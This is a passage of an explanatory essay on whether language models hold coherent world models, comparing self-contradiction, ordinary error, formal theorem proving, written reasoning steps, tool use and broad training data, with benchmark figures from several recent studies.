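
The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools. The researchers didn't test how consistent people were across repeated tries.

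Some failures do point to a missing ability. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops, that people solve 96% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved nine of them.

### Missing state or ordinary error

Mancoridis and colleagues take self-contradiction as a sign that a model has conflicting representations of the same idea. On this view, a model that gives incompatible answers about one situation has no single representation of it, just as the taxi models allowed different turns after two routes to the same place.

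The other reading is that the model has a correct world model but sometimes makes mistakes in using it, just as a person who miscounts the mugs still understands numbers. Recent results in mathematics support this reading. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a program that checks proofs. A long proof depends on definitions and assumptions introduced many steps earlier, and Lean rejects it if a single step is wrong. A system that routinely lost track of what it had established probably couldn't write such proofs.

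A theorem prover has to find a proof only once, because the checker can discard any number of failed attempts, whereas a world model has to be right after every history. Succeeding once can be much easier than succeeding consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the weakest model solved 99% of the groups at least once but only 19% consistently. Success at theorem proving is therefore strong evidence that a system can track a complicated state, but much weaker evidence that it does so reliably.

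Ordinary error seems the better explanation for the best current models' mistakes on short text problems. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 98% of the mathematics and symbol manipulation groups. But short problems don't test for the failure seen in the random-walk taxi model, which lost its position mainly on long trips.

### Written steps, tools and wide training data

A transformer that predicts the next turn has to use its layers to work out the taxi's position each time. A reasoning model can write down the current state and read it back, so two histories that produce the same written summary are more likely to get the same continuation. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistent success on mathematics and symbol manipulation fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On vision, it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%, presumably because further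 reasoning can't correct a misread picture.

Writing out intermediate steps doesn't always help. GPT-4 could reason step by step in the seating puzzles but still contradicted itself. Emami and colleagues trained some of their planners to write out the full state after every action. In Blocksworld, this raised the share of cases in which the planners ranked all legal actions above the illegal ones from 9% to 19% after optimal plans, but lowered it from 36% to 20% after random plans without repeated states.

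A language model can also use tools to keep track of the state. Three people can sit in three seats in only six ways, so a short program can list the arrangements and cross out those that a statement excludes. A language model that wrote and ran this program would only need to translate the statements correctly. Similarly, a chatbot asked for directions can call a route planner that contains the real street map. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't allow tools, so its scores may underestimate what the same models can do with them.

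The broader training data of large language models also weakens the comparison with the taxi models. A network trained on shortest routes never encounters a wrong turn, whereas a general language model is trained on text about wrong turns, closed streets and how people get around them. That doesn't mean it can apply this information to a new problem, as the force test showed. The planning study's evidence on this point is mixed. Gemma reached a reasonable level and a small transformer trained from scratch on the same plans never did, but Llama 3 also struggled despite its extensive general training.

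Testing general models for coherence is also harder. The compression measure requires a complete list of states and rules, which nobody can write for a conversation about medicine or law. Vafa and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. Researchers can instead test a language model in a small artificial world, where they know the true state, or check whether its answers to ordinary questions agree, though disagreements between those answers may have many causes.
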